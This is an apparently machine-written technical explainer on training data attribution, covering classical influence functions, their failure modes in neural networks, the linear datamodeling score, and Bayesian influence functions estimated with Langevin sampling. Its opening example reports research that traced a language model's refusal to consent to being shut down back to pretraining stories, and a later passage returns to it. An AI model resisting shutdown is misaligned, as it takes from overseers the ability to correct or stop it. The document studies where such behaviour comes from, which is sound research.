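# Bayesian influence functions and training-run unrolling for tracing model behaviour to training data

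## What does it mean to trace a model's behaviour to its training data?

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples made a machine learning model behave as it does. An attribution method takes a trained model and a behaviour of interest, and scores each training example by its effect on that behaviour. Researchers use the scores to find mislabelled data, choose data for later models, interpret what a model has learned, and trace an output to its source when copyright is in question.

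The classical tool for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data is the influence function, which Hampel described in robust statistics in 1974 and Koh and Liang brought into deep learning in 2017. It estimates what would happen if the model were retrained without a given example. This takes less computation than retraining because it needs only the finished model and the training data, but it relies on assumptions that neural networks break. Two newer approaches try to avoid those assumptions. Bayesian influence functions measure how losses vary together across many parameter settings close to the finished model. Unrolling differentiates through the optimiser steps of the training run.

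### Queries, weights and signs

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues took a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, and searched pretraining text for the sequences that most influenced that reply. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but almost none of its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. The search covered only a fraction of the pretraining data, so it may have missed stronger influences.

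The *query* is the prompt and reply that one wants to explain. A *measurement* turns the query into a number that depends on the model's parameters. The usual measurement is the loss on the query, which is low when the model gives the reply a high probability.

Every training example has a weight, which is one in ordinary training. Setting the weight to zero deletes the example, and setting it to two is equivalent to adding a second copy. The most direct test of an example's effect is *leave-one-out retraining*, which deletes the example, retrains the model, and checks how much the measurement changes. This requires one training run per example, so it is impractical for large models and datasets. The *influence score* instead uses a derivative, the rate at which the measurement changes as the example's weight increases. Deletion lowers the weight by one, so the predicted effect of deletion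 is minus the score.

For a query loss, a negative score marks a helpful example, because giving that example more weight would lower the loss. Much of the literature instead scores the effect of removing an example, which reverses the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for instance, a positive score means that deleting the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. The sign of such scores needs to be flipped before they are compared with the ones here.

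### Deriving the classical influence function

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on training example $i$ at parameters $\theta$, and let $\beta_i$ be the example's weight. Training minimises the weighted sum

$$J(\theta,\beta)=\sum_i \beta_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

Assume that for all weights close to one this sum has exactly one minimum, $\theta^*(\beta)$, and that training reaches it. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for all such weights

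$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta^*(\beta),\beta)=0.$$

Now differentiate both sides with respect to the weight of one example, $\beta_m$. The weight acts in two ways: directly, as the factor in front of $\ell_m$, and indirectly, because the minimum moves when the weight changes. Evaluated at weights of one, this gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\beta_m}+\nabla\ell_m(\theta^*)=0,$$

where $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. The implicit function theorem licenses the step. It guarantees that a differentiable $\theta^*(\beta)$ exists near the original weights, provided that the losses are twice continuously differentiable and that $H$ is invertible. Solving for the derivative and applying the chain rule to a measurement $f$ gives the score:

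$$\frac{df}{d\beta_m}=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_m(\theta^*).$$

The formula reads from right to left. The training gradient gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian turns that push into a displacement, which is longer in directions where the loss curves less. The query gradient turns the displacement into a change in the measurement.

The derivation assumes a unique minimum, convergence to that minimum, and an invertible Hessian. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, guarantee that the minimum is unique and the Hessian invertible by assuming strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upward by at least some fixed positive amount in every direction. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters satisfies this. Using the score to predict the effect of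 deleting an example requires a fourth assumption, that the effect is approximately linear in the example's weight. The score is a derivative, so it describes an infinitesimal change in weight, and the prediction extrapolates from it to the full change from one to zero.

Many papers average the training losses instead of summing them as in the formula above. With $N$ examples, averaging makes the Hessian $N$ times smaller and the score $N$ times larger, so the predicted effect of deletion includes a factor of $1/N$ to compensate. In practice, one first multiplies the query gradient by the inverse Hessian, then takes the dot product of the result with each training gradient. The slow inverse-Hessian product is then computed only once per query, regardless of the number of training examples.

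### A three-point example

Take a model with a single parameter $w$ and three training examples, $x=0$, $1$ and $5$, each with the loss $(w-x)^2/2$. The query loss is $(w-3)^2/2$. The summed training loss has its minimum at the mean, $w=2$. Each example contributes a second derivative of 1, so the summed Hessian is 3. At $w=2$ the query gradient is $-1$ and the gradient of the example $x=5$ is $-3$, and the formula gives

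$$-(-1)\cdot\tfrac13\cdot(-3)=-1.$$

The example helps because more weight on 5 would pull $w$ up towards 3. The query loss at $w=2$ is 0.5, and retraining without each example in turn gives the following.

| Example | Influence score | Predicted change in query loss if deleted | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0$ | +0.667 | −0.667 | −0.5 |
| $x=1$ | +0.333 | −0.333 | −0.375 |
| $x=5$ | −1 | +1 | +2.625 |

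The predictions have the right signs and the right order, but the predicted size for $x=5$ is badly wrong because deleting that example removes a third of the data. Without it, the summed Hessian is 2, so the same push moves the parameter by 1.5 instead of 1, and $w$ lands at 0.5. The query loss is also curved, which adds to the error. Even at the predicted position, $w=1$, the loss would have risen by 1.5. Both errors shrink as each example becomes a smaller share of the data. With a hundred copies of each point, deleting one copy of 5 has a predicted effect of 0.01 and a true effect of about 0.0101.

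### Where neural networks break the assumptions

A small change to the example is enough to make the Hessian singular. Replace $w$ with the sum of two parameters, $a+b$. Every pair with $a+b=2$ is now a minimum, and the Hessian is a two-by-two matrix whose entries are all 3, which has no inverse. While the query depends only on the sum, little harm comes of this, because movement along the flat line changes nothing that anyone measures. But suppose that the query depends on $a$ alone. How far does $a$ move when the weight on $x=5$ rises? The training loss gives no answer, since it fixes only the sum. The answer depends on how training picks a point on the line. (Gradient descent, for example, changes $a$ and $b$ by equal amounts at each step, so $a$ would take half of the movement.)

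Neural networks have very many flat directions of this kind, because they usually have more parameters than the data can determine. Statisticians call such models *singular*. The loss then has no unique minimum, so $\theta^*(\beta)$ is not well defined. Engineers also tend to stop training early, to save computation or avoid overfitting. At that point the gradient is not zero and the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, meaning the loss curves downwards in some directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on adjusting a model's internal activations, concludes that the classical formula is undefined for modern networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the original form performs poorly in practice.

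The formula has another problem that no repair to the Hessian can fix. It includes the final parameters and the training set, but not how training on that set produced those parameters. In the three-point example, one pass of gradient descent from $w=0$ with a step size of one half ends at 2.75 if the model meets the examples in the order 0, 1, 5, and at 1.125 if the order is 5, 0, 1. The effect of $x=5$ therefore depends on when the model meets it, but the formula has no term for this. It also has no term for the choice of optimiser, which influences which of many minima a network ends up in. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, point out that this causes trouble when training happens in stages, as when developers pretrain a language model on one dataset and then fine-tune it on another. Scoring an example from the first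 stage requires pooling the two datasets and assuming that the final parameters are optimal for both. That assumption may well be false, because fine-tuning often makes a network worse at what it learned earlier.

### Repairs and shortcuts

The standard fix for a singular Hessian is *damping*, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry and so raises every eigenvalue by $\lambda$. This mostly affects flat directions. With $\lambda=1$, the inverse Hessian's multiplier falls from 0.01 to 0.0099 in a direction of curvature 100, and from 1,000 to about 1 in a direction of curvature 0.001. Damping is mathematically the same as adding a penalty on the squared distance from the current parameters. In most applications someone has to choose $\lambda$, though the length of training can suggest a value.

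Damping alone may not be enough where curvature is negative, so most implementations also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. This approximation treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. For the common losses that curvature is never negative, so adding any positive damping makes the matrix invertible.

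The remaining problem is the size of the matrix, which has a row for every parameter. Koh and Liang used an iterative solver, LiSSA, which approximates the product of the inverse and a single vector and may need thousands of steps. *EK-FAC*, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, works layer by layer instead. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block of the matrix. Within a block, it treats the layer's inputs as statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. The block then factors into two much smaller matrices, and inverting those inverts the block. The eigenvalue correction uses data to re-estimate the curvature along each eigenvector of the factored block. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster, and used it to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters,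 up from a previous limit of 300 million.

*TRAK* (Park et al., 2023) compresses each gradient with a random projection, which makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert directly. It also averages over several trained models.

*Gradient similarity* ignores curvature. The score is minus the dot product of the query gradient and the training gradient, which is the influence formula with the identity matrix in place of the damped Hessian. In the three-point example, the scores are 2, 1 and −3. This order is correct because the example has only one parameter, so the inverse Hessian would just divide every score by 3. In a network, the inverse Hessian can reorder the examples because it discounts directions of high curvature, where any movement would disturb the model's predictions on much of the training set. *Steering by Influence* describes the benefit as a preference for influence specific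 to the concept under study over directions that disturb the model broadly. The benefit depends on approximating the inverse well enough. In some published comparisons, influence functions with a LiSSA solver did worse than the dot product.

### Early tests against retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) reported the best-known negative result in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining on networks of increasing size. For each comparison, they restarted training from the finished parameters with one example removed and measured the rank correlation between the estimated and true effects.

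For the Iris flower data, a network could be small enough to compute its Hessian exactly. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, gave a rank correlation of 0.97, and training without it gave 0.508. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular and damping was needed. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 for a convolutional network of 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. The choice of test image mattered almost as much, with correlations for the small convolutional network ranging from 0.38 to 0.92.

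The pattern was less consistent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. There the 13-layer network VGG13 reached 0.63 with weight decay and 0.73 without it, contrary to the general trend for both depth and regularisation. Basu and colleagues attributed the better results on CIFAR-10 to networks that were less oversized for the data, but acknowledged that precise reasons for the variation were hard to establish.

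For some years, researchers generally considered influence functions fragile in deep learning. Later work examined the standards used to judge them. Bae and colleagues (2022) asked which quantity the estimates do match, if they do not match retraining. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, returned to settings where the convexity assumption holds and examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use for validation.

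### What the estimates approximate in a network

To see how retraining differs from the influence estimate, Bae and colleagues moved from one to the other in steps, changing one thing at a time. They began with retraining from scratch without the example. The first change was to start from the finished parameters instead, which leads to a different minimum when there are many. The second was to add a penalty on distance from those parameters, which damping implies.

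The next change deals with early stopping. Suppose that training in the three-point example had stopped at $w=1$. Deleting $x=1$ and continuing to train would move $w$ by 1.5, to 2.5, but continuing with all the data would have moved it by 1 anyway. Most of the apparent effect of deletion therefore comes from the extra training. The change removes this effect by replacing the training loss with a term that penalises any departure from the model's existing predictions, so that the present parameters are optimal by construction. The last two changes are the straight-line extrapolation and the approximate solution for the inverse.

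With the network's outputs on the training set as the measure of distance, the rungs had these sizes in two of their experiments:

| Change | ResNet-20 on MNIST | Two-layer transformer on Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the finished parameters | 4.4 | 57.9 |
| Add the distance penalty | 4.1 | 30.8 |
| Hold predictions in place | 4.9 | 61.7 |
| Extrapolate in a straight line | 0.001 | 5.0 |
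| Solve approximately for the inverse | 0.002 | 3.3 |

For logistic regression, every entry is zero to three decimal places. For the networks, nearly all of the disagreement comes from the upper three rows, which are changes in the question being asked. The approximation error in the lower two rows is small.

The object that sits just above the extrapolation step has a name, the *proximal Bregman response function*. For a change $\epsilon$ in one example's share of the training loss, it returns the parameters that minimise

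$$\frac1N\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\epsilon\,\ell_m(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2,$$

where $\theta^s$ are the final parameters, converged or not. The term $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence on example $i$: the loss at the new output, minus the value that a tangent line drawn at the present output would have predicted. It is zero when the output stays the same and positive or zero otherwise. For deletion, $\epsilon$ is $-1/N$. In words, the question becomes: if the model had to do worse on this one example, while staying close to its present parameters and keeping its present predictions on the training data, where would it go? Differentiating this objective leads to the influence formula with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian, so the usual repairs give the exact derivative of this response and need no apology as approximations.

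The experiments support this, though unevenly. For ResNet-20 on MNIST, the rank correlation between influence estimates and actual changes in test loss was −0.06 for retraining from scratch, 0.09 for retraining from the finished parameters, and 0.76 for the proximal Bregman response. For the proximal Bregman response, AlexNet, another convolutional network, reached 0.99 and LeNet only 0.52. The individual figures deserve some caution because the networks were small and each comparison used 20 deleted examples, but the contrast between the three comparisons is too large and too consistent to be explained by these limitations.

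Influence functions are still very useful for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled data. In a test on MNIST where a tenth of the training examples had received random labels, checking the 20% of examples with the largest influence on their own loss found more than 80% of the wrong labels. But the proximal question is local. In the three-point example stopped at $w=1$, the gradient of $x=1$ is zero, so its influence score is zero, which matches the proximal response exactly. Yet if training runs to the end, the presence of that example determines whether $w$ finishes at 2 or 2.5. For language models, Grosse and colleagues likewise expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits or a global reorganisation of a network's representations, and they leave open how well the proximal response captures the training phenomena of real interest. An accurate answer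 to the local question therefore doesn't settle whether a model would have refused shutdown if certain stories had never been in its training data, because that is a question about retraining.

### Measuring agreement with retraining

If retraining is the target, deleting a single example is a poor test because its effect is so small compared with everything else that varies. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 between estimated and measured effects. They then trained for two more epochs without removing any image, and the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 while the loss on another rose by 0.066. Changes of that size can hide the effect of one image in a million, so the "true" effects in such a test may be mostly noise. Random choices in training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data, add more noise.

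The *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS, which also comes from Park and colleagues, avoids this by removing a great many examples at once. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. A common choice is 100 subsets, each with half of the data.
2. Train a model on each subset, repeat with several random seeds, and average the measurement on the query.
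3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, between the predictions and the averaged measurements. Then average over many queries.

A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order was no better than chance. The test takes a lot of computation. One study used 1,000 fine-tuning runs to get the ground truth for GPT-2, an early language model.

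In the three-point example, the subsets of two points are {0, 1}, {0, 5} and {1, 5}. Their summed scores are 1, −0.333 and −0.667, and the query losses after retraining on them are 3.125, 0.125 and 0. Both rank the subsets in the same order, so the LDS is 1, even though the predicted effect of removing $x=5$ was too small by a factor of more than 2.5. A high LDS is therefore evidence only about ranking, not about the size of effects. The LDS test assumes that the effects of individual examples add up across a subset, which may not hold when examples interact. Bae and colleagues also use a more direct test. They take a test example that the model classifies correctly, delete the training examples that rank highest for it, and check whether the retrained model gets it wrong.

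### How much of the error lies in the inverse Hessian

Given a workable test, we can ask how much of influence functions' error comes from a crude approximation of the inverse Hessian and how much comes from their definition. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question by improving the approximation without changing the definition.

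ASTRA combines EK-FAC with an iterative solver of the LiSSA type. The solver starts from a guess and corrects it step by step, converging more slowly in directions of low curvature. With a step size of 0.1, the error in a direction of curvature 3 shrinks by 30% at each step and is nearly gone after ten steps, while the error in a direction of curvature 0.01 shrinks by 0.1% at each step, and more than a third of it remains after a thousand. ASTRA uses the EK-FAC matrix to rescale the directions so that they converge at more similar speeds. It starts from the EK-FAC solution and usually settled in fewer than 200 steps.

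Better inverses improved attribution in almost every setting Wang and colleagues tried, from small regression tasks to GPT-2. Influence functions with ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many of these settings, and averaging the scores over several separately trained models often raised that to 0.6. The largest gain was for a convolutional network, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where ASTRA with averaging reached an LDS of 0.6, against 0.25 for EK-FAC influence functions. EK-FAC makes extra simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers, so a large solver error is plausible there, but the averaging may also explain part of the gain.

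This result is compatible with the 2022 experiments of Bae and colleagues, which found almost no solver error, because the solvers differed. Those experiments ran LiSSA for 5,000 or 10,000 steps with repeats, which is practical for 20 deletions on a small network. For large models, researchers usually use EK-FAC or stop an iterative solver early, and the inverse can then be the main source of error.

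An LDS of 0.5 from a nearly exact inverse is still far from a perfect score of 1, and computing the inverse more accurately will not close the gap. Part of the gap comes from the assumptions behind the formula. Wang and colleagues suggest that averaging over models helps because it partly compensates for the false assumption of a unique minimum, and in some settings, such as FashionMNIST, a precise inverse helped much more when they also averaged. The test itself also contributes, because halving the dataset is far from an infinitesimal change and retraining results keep some noise even when averaged. No experiment has yet measured how much of the remaining gap is due to each cause.

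Stopping the iterative solver early acts as additional damping, which suppresses the flattest directions most. When Wang and colleagues restricted the calculation to the steeper directions on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the LDS fell markedly. Without that restriction, it kept rising as the solver made progress in the flatter directions. Much of the information about which examples mattered thus lies in directions of low curvature, where the Hessian is hardest to invert and damping changes the result most.

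## How does a Bayesian influence function work?

A Bayesian influence function describes how an average over many parameter settings changes when a training example's weight changes, whereas the classical formula describes how a single minimum moves. The average can exist and change smoothly even when there is no unique minimum. Its derivative with respect to that weight is a covariance, which one can estimate by sampling, without inverting a Hessian.

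### The covariance identity

Give each parameter setting a probability density that is high where the weighted training loss $J(\theta,\beta)=\sum_i\beta_i\ell_i(\theta)$ is low:

$$p_\beta(\theta)=\frac{e^{-J(\theta,\beta)}\,\pi(\theta)}{Z(\beta)},\qquad Z(\beta)=\int e^{-J(\theta,\beta)}\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Here $\pi$ is the *prior*, the distribution over parameters before any data are observed, and $Z$ makes the density integrate to one. If each loss is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the example, as it is for language models, then $p_\beta$ with all weights equal to one is the Bayesian *posterior*, the distribution over parameters given the data. Changing one example's weight to zero gives the posterior for the data without that example.

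The measurement at the trained parameters now gives way to the expected measurement, $\mathbb{E}_\beta[f]=\int f(\theta)\,p_\beta(\theta)\,d\theta$. The *Bayesian influence function*, or BIF, is the derivative of this expectation with respect to one example's weight, taken at weights of one. To find it, write the expectation as a fraction $A/Z$, with $A(\beta)=\int f\,e^{-J}\pi\,d\theta$. The derivative of $J$ with respect to $\beta_m$ is $\ell_m$, so differentiating $e^{-J}$ multiplies it by $-\ell_m$:

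$$\frac{\partial Z}{\partial\beta_m}=-\int \ell_m\,e^{-J}\pi\,d\theta=-Z\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_m],$$

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial\beta_m}=-\int f\,\ell_m\,e^{-J}\pi\,d\theta=-Z\,\mathbb{E}[f\,\ell_m].$$

The quotient rule combines them:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[f]}{\partial\beta_m}=\frac1Z\frac{\partial A}{\partial\beta_m}-\frac{A}{Z^2}\frac{\partial Z}{\partial\beta_m}=-\mathbb{E}[f\,\ell_m]+\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_m]=-\mathrm{Cov}(f,\ell_m).$$

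The derivation uses no gradient in parameter space, Hessian or minimum. The only step that needs care is moving the derivative inside the integral. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, justify this step under the mild condition that, for all weights in some neighbourhood, the integrand and its derivative are bounded by functions with finite integrals.

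If parameter settings with a low loss on example $m$ also tend to have a low query loss, the covariance between the two losses is positive. More weight on $m$ then shifts probability towards those settings and lowers the expected query loss, so the score is negative. The covariance of an example's loss with itself is a variance, so a small increase in the example's weight can never raise its own expected loss.

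### Origins in Bayesian robustness

Statisticians knew the identity long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Giordano and colleagues trace versions of it back to Diaconis and Freedman in 1986. It belongs to the study of Bayesian robustness, which examines how much a conclusion depends on debatable choices such as the prior. Repeating an analysis for every reasonable prior is slow, but an analyst can use the covariance to calculate the conclusion's sensitivity to a small change in the prior from existing samples.

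In *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, Giordano and Broderick (2023) applied the identity to the weights of individual data points. They wanted to know how much a Bayesian estimate would vary with a different sample of data, for example how much an election forecast would change if the pollsters had interviewed other people. The usual method, the bootstrap, repeats the whole analysis on many resampled datasets. Giordano and Broderick instead computed an influence score for every data point from one set of posterior samples and estimated the variability from the spread of the scores.

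*W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (Iba, 2023) studies the matrix of covariances between all pairs of data points. The leading eigenvectors of this matrix are enough to approximate the influence scores, and the omitted eigenvalues bound the error. Both papers write the identity in terms of log-likelihoods, which are losses with the sign reversed, so their formulas have no minus sign.

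### The three-point example again

In the three-point example, take a flat prior, $\pi=1$. The summed training loss is $3(w-2)^2/2$ plus a constant, so the posterior is Gaussian with mean 2 and variance $1/3$. Write $u=w-2$. The loss on $x=5$ is then $u^2/2-3u+4.5$, and the query loss is $u^2/2-u+0.5$. For a Gaussian $u$ with mean zero and variance $s$, the variance of $u^2$ is $2s^2$, and $u$ and $u^2$ are uncorrelated. The covariance is therefore

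$$3s+\frac{s^2}{2}=1+\frac1{18},$$

and the score of $x=5$ is about −1.056.

The 1 is the classical value, and the $1/18$ comes from curvature. Both losses curve upwards, so their averages are higher when the distribution is wider, and extra weight on any example narrows the distribution. The curvature term is the same for all three examples, so the scores of $x=0$ and $x=1$ are 0.611 and 0.278 instead of 0.667 and 0.333.

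Like the classical score, the BIF extrapolates poorly to deletion in a dataset this small. Without $x=5$, the posterior has mean 0.5 and variance $1/2$, and the expected query loss rises by 2.708, whereas the BIF predicts a rise of 1.056. Iba also gives the second derivative, which is the average product of three deviations from the mean, one for the measurement and one for the loss on each of the two examples whose weights change. Taking $x=5$ for both examples gives $46/27$. Adding half of this to the prediction raises it to 1.907, which removes about half of the error.

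### A case where the classical formula is undefined

Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and the query loss and the losses on all $n$ training examples are each $w^4$. The minimum is at $w = 0$, where the second derivative is zero. The Hessian has no inverse there, so the classical formula is undefined.

The BIF with a flat prior is still easy to compute. If the weights sum to $B$, the density is proportional to $e^{-Bw^4}$. Integration by parts shows that the expected value of $w^4$ is $1/(4B)$. Raising one example's weight raises $B$ by the same amount, so the derivative is $-1/(4B^2)$, and at weights of one the score is

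$$-\frac{1}{4n^2}.$$

If someone deletes an example and retrains, the minimum stays at 0 and the trained model's query loss does not change. The damped classical score is correctly zero for any positive damping, because both gradients are zero at the minimum. The BIF is nonzero because it describes the average query loss over the distribution around 0, which becomes slightly wider with one example fewer. The BIF therefore avoids the undefined inverse by changing the quantity under study. Whether the new quantity is informative about ordinary training, which ends at a single point, depends on how closely training resembles a draw from the posterior.

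### The localised posterior

For a neural network, averaging over the whole posterior is out of reach. A developer also usually wants to explain one particular checkpoint, and the posterior includes every other network that fits the data. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, therefore replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on the checkpoint $\theta^s$:

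$$p_\gamma(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_i\ell_i(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2\Big).$$

This is the *localised posterior*, and $\gamma$ is the *localisation strength*. Lau and colleagues used the same form earlier to measure how degenerate the loss is around a checkpoint. The *local BIF* is minus the covariance under the localised posterior, $-\mathrm{Cov}_\gamma(f,\ell_m)$.

The localised posterior exists under very weak conditions. If the losses are never negative, as with a language model, the factor $e^{-\sum\ell_i}$ is at most one, and the Gaussian factor has a finite integral, so their product does too. A flat prior does not guarantee this. In the $a+b$ version of the three-point example, the posterior with a flat prior would extend infinitely along the line of minima and could not be normalised, so the movement of $a$ is still undefined.

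Localisation determines how the movement is split between $a$ and $b$. For any checkpoint on the line, the score of $x=5$ for the measurement $f=a$ is $3/(6+\gamma)$. As $\gamma$ shrinks to zero, this approaches one half, while $a+b$ moves by 1, so $a$ accounts for half of the movement. Gradient descent gives the same split. The two agree because the chosen Gaussian is equally tight in all directions. A Gaussian that was tighter in $b$ than in $a$ would give $a$ more than half, and the data can't determine which choice is right.

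Localisation also changes scores that are well defined without it. In the original three-point example with $w=2$ as the checkpoint, the variance of the localised posterior is $1/(3+\gamma)$. The score of $x=5$ depends on $\gamma$ as follows, with the damped classical score for comparison.

| Localisation strength $\gamma$ | Local BIF | Classical score with damping $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.056 | −1 |
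| 3 | −0.514 | −0.5 |
| 30 | −0.0914 | −0.0909 |

Each row is the correct derivative for its own distribution, and a larger $\gamma$ gives the parameters less freedom to respond to the example. The localisation strength therefore partly defines what a score measures, so a score reported without it is incomplete.

The local BIF can be computed at any point in training, because its definition does not require the checkpoint to be a minimum, but it is harder to interpret away from a minimum. Suppose training in the three-point example stopped at $w=1$, and let $\gamma=3$. The training data pull the distribution towards 2 and the Gaussian pulls it towards 1, so its centre is at 1.5. The damped classical score of $x=1$ is zero, because that example has no gradient at $w=1$. Its local BIF is about 0.11, because at $w=1.5$ the example pulls $w$ away from 3, the value that minimises the query's loss.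 The local BIF therefore includes some of the effect of further training, and it includes less when the localisation is stronger.

### Recovering the damped classical score

The close agreement between the columns of the table has a general explanation. Suppose that $\theta^s$ is a minimum of the training loss, and that the localised posterior is narrow enough for a quadratic to describe the loss wherever the density is appreciable. With $\delta=\theta-\theta^s$,

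$$\sum_i\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2\approx\text{constant}+\frac12\,\delta^\top(H+\gamma I)\,\delta.$$

The localised posterior is then approximately Gaussian, with covariance matrix $\Sigma=(H+\gamma I)^{-1}$. Statisticians call this the *Laplace approximation*. Next, expand the measurement to second order, using its gradient $g_f$ and its own Hessian $H_f$ at the checkpoint:

$$f(\theta)\approx f(\theta^s)+g_f^\top\delta+\frac12\,\delta^\top H_f\,\delta.$$

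Expand $\ell_m$ in the same way. The constants contribute nothing to a covariance, and a linear term has zero covariance with a quadratic one because the Gaussian is symmetric. What remains is

$$-\mathrm{Cov}_\gamma(f,\ell_m)\approx-g_f^\top(H+\gamma I)^{-1}g_m-\frac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H_f\,\Sigma\,H_m\,\Sigma\big).$$

The first term is the classical influence score with damping $\gamma$, and the second is the curvature term. In the three-point example with $\gamma=3$, they are $-1/2$ and $-1/72$, and the formula is exact because every loss is quadratic.

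For a regular model, meaning one with an invertible Hessian, the first term dominates when there is a lot of data. $H$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the first term shrinks like $1/n$ and the second like $1/n^2$. Giordano and Broderick prove a result of this kind for the ordinary posterior. They assume a fixed number of parameters, a unique optimum at which the curvature is positive in every direction, and losses that are four times differentiable. They also show that when the number of parameters grows with the data, their estimate of variability need not converge to the right value, though they argue that it can remain a good approximation.

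Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not meet these assumptions. In a flat direction $H$ contributes nothing, so near the checkpoint only the localisation confines the distribution. The distribution's width no longer shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and the higher-order terms can matter however much data there is. In the $w^4$ case both terms of the formula are zero, so the entire score comes from terms the formula omits. Strong localisation improves the Gaussian approximation, but the local BIF is then little more than another way to compute damped influence. With weak localisation the two can differ, and a test against retraining is needed to tell whether the local BIF is better.

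### Estimating the covariance by sampling

To estimate the covariance, one needs draws from the localised posterior. Kreer and colleagues use *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, or SGLD, which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. It adds noise to ordinary gradient steps:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\frac{n\tau}{m}\sum_{k\in B_t}\nabla\ell_k(\theta_t)+\gamma(\theta_t-\theta^s)\Big)+\xi_t,\qquad \xi_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\epsilon I).$$

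Here $B_t$ is a random mini-batch of $m$ examples, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and $\tau$ is the inverse temperature, which is 1 for the posterior defined above. The factor $n/m$ scales the mini-batch up to represent the full training set. The second term pulls the parameters back towards the checkpoint. The noise $\xi_t$ keeps the parameters moving, so they don't settle near the minimum of the localised loss. If the steps are small enough, the parameters visit each region roughly in proportion to its probability.

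The procedure is as follows:

1. Start a chain of SGLD steps at the checkpoint. Some runs discard the first steps, a period called *burn-in*.
2. At each later step, run the model on every training example to be scored and on every query, and record the losses. The sequence of losses on one example is its *loss trace*.
3. Take the next SGLD step with a fresh mini-batch, and repeat until the chain has the required number of draws.
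4. Run several independent chains and pool their traces.
5. Compute the sample covariance between each training example's trace and each query's trace, and reverse its sign.

The published pseudocode returns the covariance, whose sign must be reversed before a negative score means a helpful example. Kreer and colleagues ran 15 chains of 1,000 draws each for an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They ran 5 chains of 1,000 draws for a language model, after a burn-in of 100.

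In the three-point example, if the draws were $w=1.5$, 2 and 2.5, the loss trace for $x=5$ would be 6.125, 4.5, 3.125 and the trace for the query would be 1.125, 0.5, 0.125. Both losses fall as $w$ increases, and their sample covariance is 0.755. The exact covariance for $\gamma=3$ is 0.514, so the estimate has the right sign, but three draws are far too few to estimate the size accurately.

The sampler needs gradients of the training loss, but scoring needs only loss values. The method therefore works for any differentiable architecture, while EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers. However, it must compute the loss on every scored example and query at each draw. In tests on small image classifiers, its scores predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC's did.

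### Normalised and per-token scores

Examples whose losses vary a lot under almost any change to the parameters can dominate a ranking by covariance. Kreer and colleagues therefore also use a *normalised BIF*, which divides the BIF by the standard deviations of the two losses. The result is minus the Pearson correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

Normalising discards information about the size of an example's influence. In the three-point example with $\gamma=3$, the raw scores of $x=0$, 1 and 5 are 0.32, 0.15 and −0.51, while the normalised scores are 0.91, 0.85 and −0.98. The raw score of $x=0$ is about twice that of $x=1$, but their normalised scores are almost equal. A normalised score measures how consistently two losses move together. It is not the derivative with respect to the example's weight, so it cannot predict how much a deletion would change the query loss.

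For language models, the scores can be broken down further into scores for individual tokens, the words and word fragments that the model predicts one at a time. The loss on a sequence is the sum of its token losses, and the covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances between their parts, so one set of draws gives a score for each training token's effect on each query token. EK-FAC, as usually implemented, gives each training token's effect only on the query as a whole. Summing the BIF over the query's tokens gives the same kind of score.

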